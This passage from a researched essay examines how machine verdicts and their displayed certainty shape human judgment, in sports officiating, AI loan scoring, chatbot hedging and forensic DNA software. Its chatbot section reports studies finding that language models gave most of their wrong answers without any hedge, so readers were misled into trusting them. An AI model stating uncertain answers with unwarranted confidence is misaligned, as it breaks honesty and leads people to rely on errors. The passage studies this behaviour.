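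The sports website Defector concedes that a human would be no more accurate within the machine's margin of error, but says that always deferring to the machine "feels philosophically wrong". It suggests that many people would rather have a human make the mistakes. This may be a good reason to keep umpires, but it is a preference about who should make the errors, and someone could hold it while knowing exactly how large the machine's errors are.

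The league's own grading of umpires is harder to reconcile with a definite verdict. The Athletic reported in April 2026 that MLB's internal evaluations include a buffer around the edge of the zone, while challenges have none. For two decades the buffer was two inches on each side of the edge, and a new labour agreement cut it to three-quarters of an inch for 2025, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025). FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* (2025) describes some buffer as necessary because calling pitches is so difficult.

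The two policies are compatible because one evaluates the umpire and the other decides the pitch. An umpire who misses a pitch by half an inch may have done his job well, but the batter still deserves the correct call. A performance review can also set aside a doubtful pitch, whereas the game has to count it as a ball or a strike. However, spectators also use the game's verdict to judge the umpire, which can mislead them about how well he did his job. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026), summarising The Athletic, said some umpires were "quietly stewing" over a "near-impossible standard".

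### Can the machine's reading define a strike?

UmpScorecards, an independent website that grades umpires from tracking data, has gone further than the league, which only narrowed its grading buffer. The website used to count a call as wrong only when it was nearly certain that the umpire had missed it, partly because nobody could say exactly where the strike zone was. In 2026 it adopted the ABS zone and dropped this tolerance. Its *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains the decision by calling the challenge system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The argument is that if the ABS zone can overturn an umpire, it is the working definition of the strike zone, and the website should grade against it.

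ABS does redefine the strike zone. According to Defector, the 2026 rulebook still describes a zone from the hollow beneath the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and a pitch counts as a strike if it passes through any part of that space above the plate. ABS uses fixed percentages of the batter's height and checks the ball at only one point, halfway across the plate. A curving pitch can therefore clip the front of the rulebook's zone, drop below it by the middle of the plate, and appear on the screen as a "ball", which is the correct call under the challenge rules.

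This justifies grading umpires against the new rectangle, but it doesn't justify dropping the tolerance, because the cameras can still be wrong even if a rule defines the rectangle exactly. If a pitch touches the rectangle and the cameras place it 0.1 inch outside, the pitch was a strike by the new definition and the reading was wrong. UmpScorecards estimated that removing the tolerance would add about 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches to umpires' records, and the change of zone about another 0.5, so their grades would fall even if they called every pitch as before.

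To remove the error altogether, the sport would need a stronger rule, under which a strike is whatever the system reports. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted most games with one he called "scorer's discretion". In most games the scorer's ruling is final but can still be mistaken, because the scorer is supposed to apply a rule. In "scorer's discretion" the score is whatever the scorer says, so nobody could criticise a ruling as wrong.

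MLB's system is much closer to Hart's ordinary game. The league publishes a margin of error for the reading, which would make no sense if the reading defined the strike, because then it could not be wrong. The reading also has no effect on most pitches. Games in Triple-A, the highest minor league, averaged about 290 pitches in 2025, and at that rate ABS decides fewer than two pitches in a hundred. The umpire's call decides the rest, so a pitch that missed the rectangle still counts as a strike if the umpire called it one and nobody objected.

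A sport could reasonably adopt the stronger rule, since players can adapt to any standard that stays the same. But they would then be adapting to whatever the cameras measure, so an engineer who improved baseball's tracking software would be changing the rules of the game.

### Equal treatment

Unlike umpires' zones, the ABS zone doesn't change with the score or the batter's reputation. Umpires are more likely to call a ball when the batter has two strikes and no balls, and a strike when he has three balls and no strikes. In April 2026, Philadelphia's Kyle Schwarber had three balls and no strikes when the umpire called a strike on a pitch above the zone. He challenged the call, walked to first base, and scored the winning run later in the inning.

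Korea's top baseball league has used the technology to call every pitch since 2024, which offers evidence about how reputation affects umpires' calls. Song, Kang and Paulsen (2026), in *Technology adoption and bias in officiating*, found that star hitters there struck out more and walked less than other hitters after the change. Their raw hitting power showed no similar decline. It looks as though umpires had been favouring star hitters, though not necessarily star pitchers, who lost nothing measurable.

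The challenge system uses the same strike zone for everyone, but some players and teams benefit more than others. Catchers won 59 percent of their challenges in 2026, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent. The Associated Press reported estimates that the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs over the season by challenging well, while Cleveland lost 13.4. A wrong call stands if the player it hurts doesn't notice, or if his team has no challenges left.

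Posnanski asks why a league that can judge a pitch almost perfectly would let an umpire guess. Accuracy and equal treatment do seem to favour using the machine for every pitch, and MLB has not gone that far mainly because people in baseball didn't want it to. In a 2024 league poll, 61 percent of team personnel preferred challenges and 11 percent wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47 percent and 23 percent.

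### How umpires respond to being overruled

A final verdict from a machine can also change the human decisions that come before it. MLB said umpires called 93.5 percent of pitches correctly in the first two weeks of the 2026 season, up from 92.7 percent over the same number of games a year earlier. Two weeks of games can't show that the challenges caused the improvement, but retired umpires had expected their successors to adjust. "As an umpire, what you're trying to do is not get overturned," said one of them, Dale Scott.

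Tennis provides better evidence. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, 2024) compares umpires' calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them with Hawk-Eye. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once the machine could overrule them. But they also called more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer good balls out and missed more balls that were out.

Almog and colleagues attribute both changes to how unpleasant umpires find being publicly overruled. This gives umpires a reason to pay more attention and to avoid whichever mistake is more embarrassing. In tennis that is probably the wrong "out" call, because it stops a rally that should have continued. The umpires changed their behaviour, including the type of mistake they made, because they knew a verdict might follow. This was not deference in the usual sense, since they made their calls before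 seeing a verdict.

A final machine verdict can leave some human error in place. Under a challenge system, the machine corrects only the errors that players contest, and the umpires' remaining errors may tilt towards one side.

### Offside lines and a switched-off court

Football has tried allowing a margin of error in offside decisions. An attacker is offside if, when a teammate plays the ball to him, he is nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Video officials check this by choosing the frame in which the pass was made and comparing the players' positions. At 50 frames per second, an attacker and a defender moving in opposite directions at a combined 8 metres per second change their relative position by 16 cm between frames, so a line drawn to the nearest centimetre looks much more precise than it is.

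England's Premier League applies a 5 cm offside tolerance in the attacker's favour, which it kept when it introduced semi-automated offside technology in April 2025. The tolerance reduces the number of goals that officials wrongly disallow. Close calls remain, because somebody still has to separate an attacker who is 4.9 cm offside from one who is 5.1 cm offside. The league moved the threshold, as the police did with the radar, because it regards wrongly disallowing a goal as worse than wrongly allowing one. MLB regards its two mistakes as equally bad, so it has no such reason to move the edge of the strike zone.

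Tennis went furthest towards the definite verdict. Scientific American said the men's professional tour would drop line judges entirely by 2025 because electronic line calling was so much more accurate than humans. Wimbledon also replaced its line judges that year. The system announced its calls immediately, and players had no human call to challenge. Its errors on close balls were presumably no worse than those of the system that decided the 2007 final, but its best-known failure was not a small measurement error.

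In a fourth-round match on Centre Court, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball clearly long, but no call came. An operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court, and the system missed three calls before anybody realised. The umpire ordered a replay of the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. The organisers apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking during a match.

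This was a system failure, and a measured error rate does not show how often such failures happen. An error circle would not have helped, because there was no reading to put it around. A line judge would have easily called a ball that far out, but the court had none. Baseball is safer in this respect because the umpire calls every pitch first. The game still has a decision when the cameras fail, and the umpire stays in practice.

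### When less detail leads to better decisions

In sport the machine's verdict is binding, but elsewhere a machine usually advises a person who is free to ignore it. In an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that people did better with a simplified estimate than with a full one.

The specialists read simplified versions of real loan applications and approved those they expected the applicant to repay on time. They earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI model's score for the applicant, shown as a probability. The other three groups learned only whether the score was above their group's cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that the 50 percent cut-off would work best, because someone relying only on the score should switch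 from denying to approving at that point.

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50 percent were the most accurate group. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than specialists who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those with the full score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered a choice, more than half of participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full probability.

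A perfectly rational decision-maker could never benefit from losing information, since she could ignore any extra detail. Real people may misjudge how much weight a number deserves, and showing them a coarser result can correct for this. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40 percent chance of repaying, and the AI estimates 56 percent. She should follow the AI, because in this experiment the specialists' own judgments added nothing to the model's predictions. But if she averages the two figures, she gets 48 percent and wrongly denies the loan. If she is told only that the AI's estimate is above 50 percent, and such estimates average 75 percent, she averages 40 and 75 to get 57.5 percent and approves the loan.

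The coarse signal works by grouping the 56 percent case, which she would get wrong, with stronger cases that she would get right. Dreyfuss and Hoong call the range of scores where a person does not make the rational choice a "disagreement region", and a well-placed cut-off shrinks it. But the grouping can also cause errors. If the specialist had started at 20 percent and seen a score of 95 percent, she would have averaged them to 57.5 percent and approved. If she had seen only "above 50 percent", she would have arrived at 47.5 percent and denied a very good applicant. The experiment suggests that the gains outweigh such losses when the cut-off is in the right place. The other two cut-offs did worse, so simplicity alone does not explain the result.

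This is good evidence that showing the full estimate isn't always best, but it supports a narrower practice than presenting an estimate as certain. The participants knew they were seeing a model's score compared with a stated cut-off, and nobody told them that an applicant "will repay". The bonus also treated the two mistakes as equal. A real lender usually loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so it would need a different threshold.

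The specialists' lack of extra knowledge matters even more. The improvement of 4 percentage points closed 40 percent of the gap to ideal decisions, so even the best group remained about 6 points below what it could have achieved by always following the score. The coarse signal helped by bringing people closer to full deference, which was the right policy for this task. A loan officer who knows something the model doesn't, such as that the applicant has just lost her job, needs to know whether the score was 51 or 95 percent to decide how much that fact should count.

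### Where a rule cannot settle the question

The argument from definition is much weaker outside sport. A league can decide what a strike is because strikes exist only within its rules. A court can make its verdict final, but the verdict doesn't change whether the defendant committed the crime, and people can later show that the court was wrong. Some medical categories do depend on a rule, and doctors have changed the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension. But changing the cut-off doesn't by itself change who will have a stroke. An agency can likewise define "high risk" as any score above seven, but that definition doesn't determine who will be arrested next year.

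The need for a decision carries over, since a judge has to release or detain a defendant, and a doctor has to operate or wait. But the case for following the reading at 51 percent depended on both mistakes being equally bad. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal, so they should not convict anyone on a reading that is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Whoever sets the threshold has to know how large the error is and how bad each mistake would be. If a software company sets it and a judge answers for the decision, the judge needs that information too.

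Sport's machines are also easier to check. Engineers can film thousands of bounces with a faster camera and learn how often the system is wrong. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a court that detains a defendant never finds out what he would have done if released.

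## The case that display matters little, and the experiments that test it

Sceptics doubt that the form of a machine's output changes what people do with it, as both critics and defenders of definite verdicts assume. They think people follow or ignore a machine mainly because of its record, the stakes and their confidence in their own judgment, so adding an error range to the screen would change few decisions. They point out that people often reject good advice from machines, which would be odd if definite displays were so persuasive. They also think critics have relied on exaggerated findings about the power of pictures and figures.

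Some evidence from sport and experiments with AI advisers fits this view. In Dubai, two players and an umpire disbelieved Hawk-Eye's verdict because they could see the ball's mark on the court. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed chances for help more often than wrong advice misled them. But neither case isolates the effect of the display. To do that, researchers have to give similar people the same claim in different forms and compare the responses. They have done so with brain scans, bar charts and hedges such as "I'm not sure, but".

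### The machine's record

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of people rejecting good advice. Participants staked a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which in some studies meant their own. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

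Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This looks like the opposite result, but their participants had no record of the algorithm's performance and had not seen it fail. The preference also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Confidence in one's own judgment does seem to matter, as the sceptics say.

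Neither team varied the display, so none of this shows that it is unimportant. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied both a model's accuracy and the confidence it displayed for each prediction. According to the summary of their study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), stated confidence changed what people believed about the model's answers, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

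A machine's good or bad record can therefore outweigh the display, but only if people see the record. Someone who follows a weather forecast finds out the next day whether it rained. Tennis spectators, courts and banks rarely find out whether the machine was right, so they have little evidence to weigh against the impression the display gives them.

The claim about stakes is harder to assess because participants in most of the experiments on pictures and wording received the same course credit or flat payment whether or not they answered correctly. People may examine a verdict more carefully when it could send them to prison, or they may be more anxious to have a machine decide.

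### Brain images

The best-known evidence that pictures influence people's judgement involves brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the oxygen level of blood, and software turns these into coloured regions on a picture of a brain. Like a Hawk-Eye animation, the picture is a reconstruction that looks like a direct view.

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) tested whether brain images make scientific claims more credible. In the first experiment, 156 students each read three invented news articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. All three contained a flawed argument. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the brain's temporal lobe. The students rated on a four-point scale whether the reasoning made sense, and gave the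 highest ratings to articles with a brain image. Bar graphs made no difference to this rating.

A second experiment with 128 students compared the brain image with a colourful map of the same activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image again scored higher, but the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article headlined "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image. Those who saw the image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector. The standardised effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

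Other academics drew much stronger claims from these results. One medical journal article said that brain images "can be extremely misleading". Michael, Newman and colleagues had hoped to build on the finding but could not reproduce it reliably (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). They then repeated the BBC experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people, including university students, school pupils, members of the public and online workers.

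When they combined these experiments with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, equivalent to 7 readers in 100 moving up one step. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.14. The original experiment had found a difference of 0.26 points. A very small effect remains possible, but the larger one that had worried people is unlikely.

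Michael and colleagues also tested whether the public had become more sceptical about neuroscience. They repeated another well-known experiment, in which irrelevant phrases such as "brain scans indicate" made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying, and this effect replicated. Across the original study and five new experiments with about 800 people, the phrases raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is about 7 percent of the scale's range, compared with about 2 percent for the brain image.

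The articles without a brain image still described brain scans, so the picture may have added little because the text had already persuaded readers. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah reached a similar conclusion from their own experiments. Hook told Munoz, who was writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that neuroscience may have special persuasive power but that this is "not necessarily a property of brain images themselves".

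Readers' existing opinions also affect how much credit they give to neuroscience. In two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a new study. Participants judged the same study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and criticised it when it did not. This supports the sceptics' view that much of people's trust or distrust comes from opinions they already hold.

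The evidence on jurors is less settled. Michael and colleagues cite several studies in which brain images had little or no independent effect on verdicts, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes the results of juror research as divided.

### Bar charts

The psychologists Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported an even more surprising effect, because their pictures were easy to understand. Tal described the studies in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first, 61 people read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87 to 47 percent, and half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 96.55 percent said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 67.74 percent of those who read only the text.

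The large gap in percentages comes from small groups, 28 of 29 people against 21 of 31. The difference was more modest on a nine-point scale of effectiveness, at 6.83 against 6.12. A second study with 56 students found 5.75 against 4.66, and Tal also reported a successful repeat with 111 people in the same laboratory. Tal and Wansink thought people associate graphs with science, partly because the effect was larger among participants who agreed with the statement "I believe in science".

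Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that a chart might persuade people by helping them see how well the drug worked, which would give them good reason to be persuaded. They ran four replications with a total of 623 people. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly.

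FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of Tal and Wansink's work and records it as failed. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018) reported that Wansink had retracted other papers, which is another reason for caution about the original. But the failed replications would count against the effect even if nobody had questioned Wansink's work, because they used ten times as many people as the first study.

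### Precise figures and unsure advisers

*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people also treat a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. This is a sensible assumption about people, since someone who guesses that a jar holds 1,127 sweets is more likely to have a method than someone who says "about a thousand".

The number of digits a machine displays may depend only on how a programmer formatted the screen. Hawk-Eye Innovations gave Nadal's ball a margin of 1 mm, well below the system's average error. A spectator who read that figure as she would a person's estimate could think it was far more certain than it was. But Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues studied human advisers, so their results don't show that people draw the same conclusion from a machine's digits.

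*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether people think less of advisers who express uncertainty, as a machine does when it shows the likely error in its estimate. In eleven studies, 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events, such as the result of a game, after receiving advice. They rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range of outcomes, stating a probability, or saying that one result was more likely than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

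Describing an uncertain event confidently is different from sounding unsure of oneself. "There is a 59 percent chance that the ball was in" is a confident statement about an uncertain event. A broadcaster who fears that such a caption would make the technology look incompetent may be worrying too much. But Gaertig and Simmons measured what people thought of advice, not whether they would have noticed when it was wrong.

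### Hedged answers from chatbots

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text, and give their verdicts in sentences. An unhedged sentence is a case of rendered certainty if the model's answer was close to a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of models' wrong answers carried no hedge.

Readers respond strongly to wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88 percent for "I'm sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" got 68 percent. All the published figures are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments for each phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4 and 88 percent is far too large to dismiss. These figures measure reliance in general,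 whereas a hedge is most useful if it makes people reject wrong answers and still accept right ones.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One group saw the answers without hedges. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

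On the four questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people without AI. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 percent and reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent. Impersonal hedges also raised accuracy and reduced agreement, but not by statistically significant amounts. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better overall than those without AI, who scored 74.2 percent.

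Poelitz and colleagues targeted some of their hedges better. They had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out. Most participants could not see the AI's pieces and had to rely on its messages. The AI had picked the wrong piece about 64 percent of the time. Participants who read its original messages accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves and 79 percent of its right ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

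Another group saw the same messages with an exact description of the piece the AI had chosen. They accepted only 57 percent of the wrong moves, and still 79 percent of the right ones. The descriptions brought this improvement without any hedging, by letting people notice when the piece was not the one they wanted. Two more groups saw the descriptions with hedges added. For one, the researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, hedges appeared wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

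| Experiment and type of hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with hedging | Right answers accepted, without → with hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: first person, placed at random | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| Kim and colleagues: impersonal, placed at random | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Poelitz and colleagues: placed only on wrong moves | 57% → 36% | 79% → 74% |
| Poelitz and colleagues: placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 57% → 50% | 79% → 60% |

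Acceptance of right answers fell in every row. Researchers came closest to the ideal when they hedged only the wrong moves, since the small drop in acceptance of right moves could easily be due to chance. But no real product could place its hedges this well, because a system that could identify its wrong answers could correct them.

For every 100 moves, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty would lead people to accept about four fewer wrong moves but also seven fewer right ones. This is because the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Of the moves it hedged, 69 percent were wrong, compared with 64 percent of all its moves. When it hedged a right move, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 percent. These comparisons with the unhedged descriptions were not statistically significant, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. Participants were also judging recordings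 and saying what they would do, and they might treat an AI partner differently in a live game.

Random hedges probably reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones because they made people check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one, even if the hedge that prompted it was random.

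### When a hedge improves decisions

Whether hedging helps overall depends on how often the hedged answers are right. Suppose that a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by a percentage points and of right answers by b points, and that a share p of the hedged answers are right. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, the change in the reader's accuracy on hedged answers is

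(1 − p) × a − p × b

This is positive only when p is less than a/(a + b). For the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested, a was 8.4 and b was 3.0, so hedging helps if fewer than about 74 percent of the hedged answers are right. For impersonal hedges, which made people miss more right answers, the limit is about 57 percent. These limits are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions. Still, the result might not carry over to a better system, because the AI in the experiment was right only half the time. If a chatbot were right 90 percent of the time and hedged at random, first-person hedges would make its readers about 2 points less accurate on the hedged answers.

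Real chatbots don't hedge entirely at random. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 36 percent of the hedged answers were right, which is well below both limits, so a reader who responded like Kim's participants would gain from those hedges. But the models rarely hedged. They hedged about a quarter of their wrong answers, and 40 percent of their unhedged answers were wrong. A reader who treated unhedged answers as safe would still make many mistakes.

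The reader also needs a better source to turn to. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, using only the explanation it gave. The researchers also had the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants did not see. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about 59 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information the models had about their own reliability.

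The researchers then varied the wording. Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and those that began "I am sure" raised it. Each answer appeared with every wording across participants, so the hedge lowered confidence whether or not the answer was right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Extra length is therefore a display effect in the critics' sense, because it raises trust without giving readers useful information.

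When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The questions were hard, and participants had only their own knowledge and the AI's response to go on. They chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of those questions.

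Kim's participants could search the web, so doubting the AI led some of them to the right answer. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments had nothing better than the AI's answer, even when they doubted it. Following it was usually their best option, as it was for the loan specialists whose own judgment added nothing to the model's score.

First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much they would want to use it, on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.25 without hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people dislike advisers who sound unsure of themselves but don't mind hearing that a question is uncertain. Companies face an awkward choice, because only the first-person hedges clearly improved accuracy.

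### Which displays have a demonstrated effect

The sceptics are right that decorative pictures matter little. Adding a brain image to an article has at most a tiny effect, and the persuasive effect of a simple bar chart disappeared in larger experiments. But wording does matter. Irrelevant neuroscience phrases make bad explanations more convincing, longer explanations raise confidence in a chatbot, and hedges change both belief and acceptance. Hedges usually lower acceptance of right and wrong answers together. When placed accurately, they come closer to lowering acceptance of only the wrong ones. They can also help by prompting readers to check a better source.

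These experiments don't settle Collins and Evans's complaint about Hawk-Eye, because the brain images and bar charts illustrated claims that readers already had in the text, whereas the animation of a ball landing on a line is the verdict itself. To test the complaint, researchers would have to show viewers the same close call with and without its margin of error.

In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues let one group look at the AI's board while reading its original, unhedged messages. The AI sounded about as confident to them as to the other participants, but they accepted only 30 percent of its wrong moves instead of 78 percent. They also accepted fewer of its right moves, 65 percent instead of 79. When they could see which piece the AI had placed, they caught most of its errors despite the confident wording.

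## Forensic software: do courts see the error?

Jurors have no direct way to check forensic software, unlike the people in the puzzle experiment who could see the AI's board. They can't look at a plastic bag and see whose skin cells are on it, so they depend on a figure from a program and on an expert who explains it. A court can refuse the figure until somebody states its error, or admit it and leave the other side to raise the error. Courts in the United States and England have mostly admitted such figures.

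### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare people at about twenty places in the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Everyone inherits two of these variants, called alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A machine plots the alleles in a sample as peaks, and more DNA makes a taller peak.

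If several people have touched an object, their peaks appear on the same chart, with no labels to show which peaks are whose. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* explains that samples from handled objects often contain very little DNA, which makes the chart less reliable. An allele may fail to appear ("drop-out"), a stray one may appear ("drop-in"), and one person's two alleles may produce peaks of unequal height.

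Probabilistic genotyping software tries out the combinations of alleles that the contributors might have had and estimates how well each would explain the peaks. Its output is a likelihood ratio, which shows how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

LR = Pr(peaks, if the suspect contributed) / Pr(peaks, if a stranger contributed instead)

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim with alleles 14 and 15 and from one unknown person, and it has peaks at 14, 15 and 16. If we ignore drop-out and drop-in, the 16 must have come from the unknown person. The software weights each pair of alleles that person could have by how well it explains the peak heights.

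| Unknown person's alleles | Share of population | Weight, model A | Weight, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 | 4% | 0.10 | 0.495 |
| 15 and 16 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 16 and 16 | 4% | 0.10 | 0.495 |

The suspect has alleles 15 and 16. Under model A, the numerator is 0.80. The denominator averages the weights over the population, which gives 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.104, so the ratio is about 7.7 in favour of his having contributed. Model B makes different assumptions about how much peak heights vary, and under those assumptions his pair fits the peaks poorly. The ratio is then 0.01/0.0408, or about 0.25, so the same peaks favour his not having contributed by about four to one.

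The program then multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so a small difference at each locus becomes a large difference in the total. A ratio of 2 at each of 21 loci gives a total of about 2.1 million, while a ratio of 1.5 gives about 5,000.

Analysts also make choices that affect the figure, including how many people they assume contributed and which population supplies the allele frequencies. Most laboratories set an analytical threshold, a height below which they ignore peaks as possible noise. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014) objected in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* that thresholds discard a lot of identifying information. Mark Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele, which doesn't use a laboratory-set threshold, unlike STRmix, its main rival in the United States.

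### The ratio is not the probability of guilt

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. It tells the jury how far to move from wherever the other evidence has left them:

odds after the test = LR × odds before the test

Suppose 10,000 people could have left the DNA and no other evidence singles out the suspect. The odds before the test are 1 to 9,999, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 10, or a 9 percent probability. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to ten people, the same ratio would give odds of about 111 to 1, or 99 percent. Someone who concludes from the ratio alone that the suspect almost certainly left the DNA commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

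Even at 99 percent, the calculation concerns only whose DNA is in the sample. The suspect may have touched the bag innocently, or shaken hands with someone who then touched it. The ratio does not account for this, and it usually leaves out the chance that the laboratory swapped or contaminated a sample. If such mistakes would produce a false match once in 1,000 tests, even a reported ratio of a billion gives the jury no stronger evidence than a ratio of about 1,000.

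### One plastic bag, two programs

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a California drug case that allowed a rare direct comparison of the two programs. Both assessed the same item, a plastic bag that had held drugs. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele's ratio for the same hypothesis was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

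William Thompson had advised the prosecution, which wanted to exclude DNA evidence that helped the defendant. He went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the thresholds, the modelling methods and the estimated proportions of each person's DNA. He also criticised an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign ratios at some loci.

Both developers' sides replied, and both blamed the input. Perlin, Butt and Wilson, in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, noted that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units of peak height, had used 24. They reran STRmix at other thresholds, as did Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, who replied for the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023).

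| Program and assumptions | Threshold | Ratio against contribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 90 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 24 | Thompson |
| STRmix | 25 | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix | 20 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix | 10 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, assuming three contributors | 10 | 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |
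| TrueAllele, as reported in the case | none | 1.2 million or more | Thompson |

Perlin and colleagues concluded that more data yields more information. The results broadly fit this, although the ratio fell when they lowered the threshold from 20 to 10. The number of contributors mattered at least as much as the amount of data. Two runs by different teams at the same threshold gave ratios of 4.8 million with two contributors and 4 with three.

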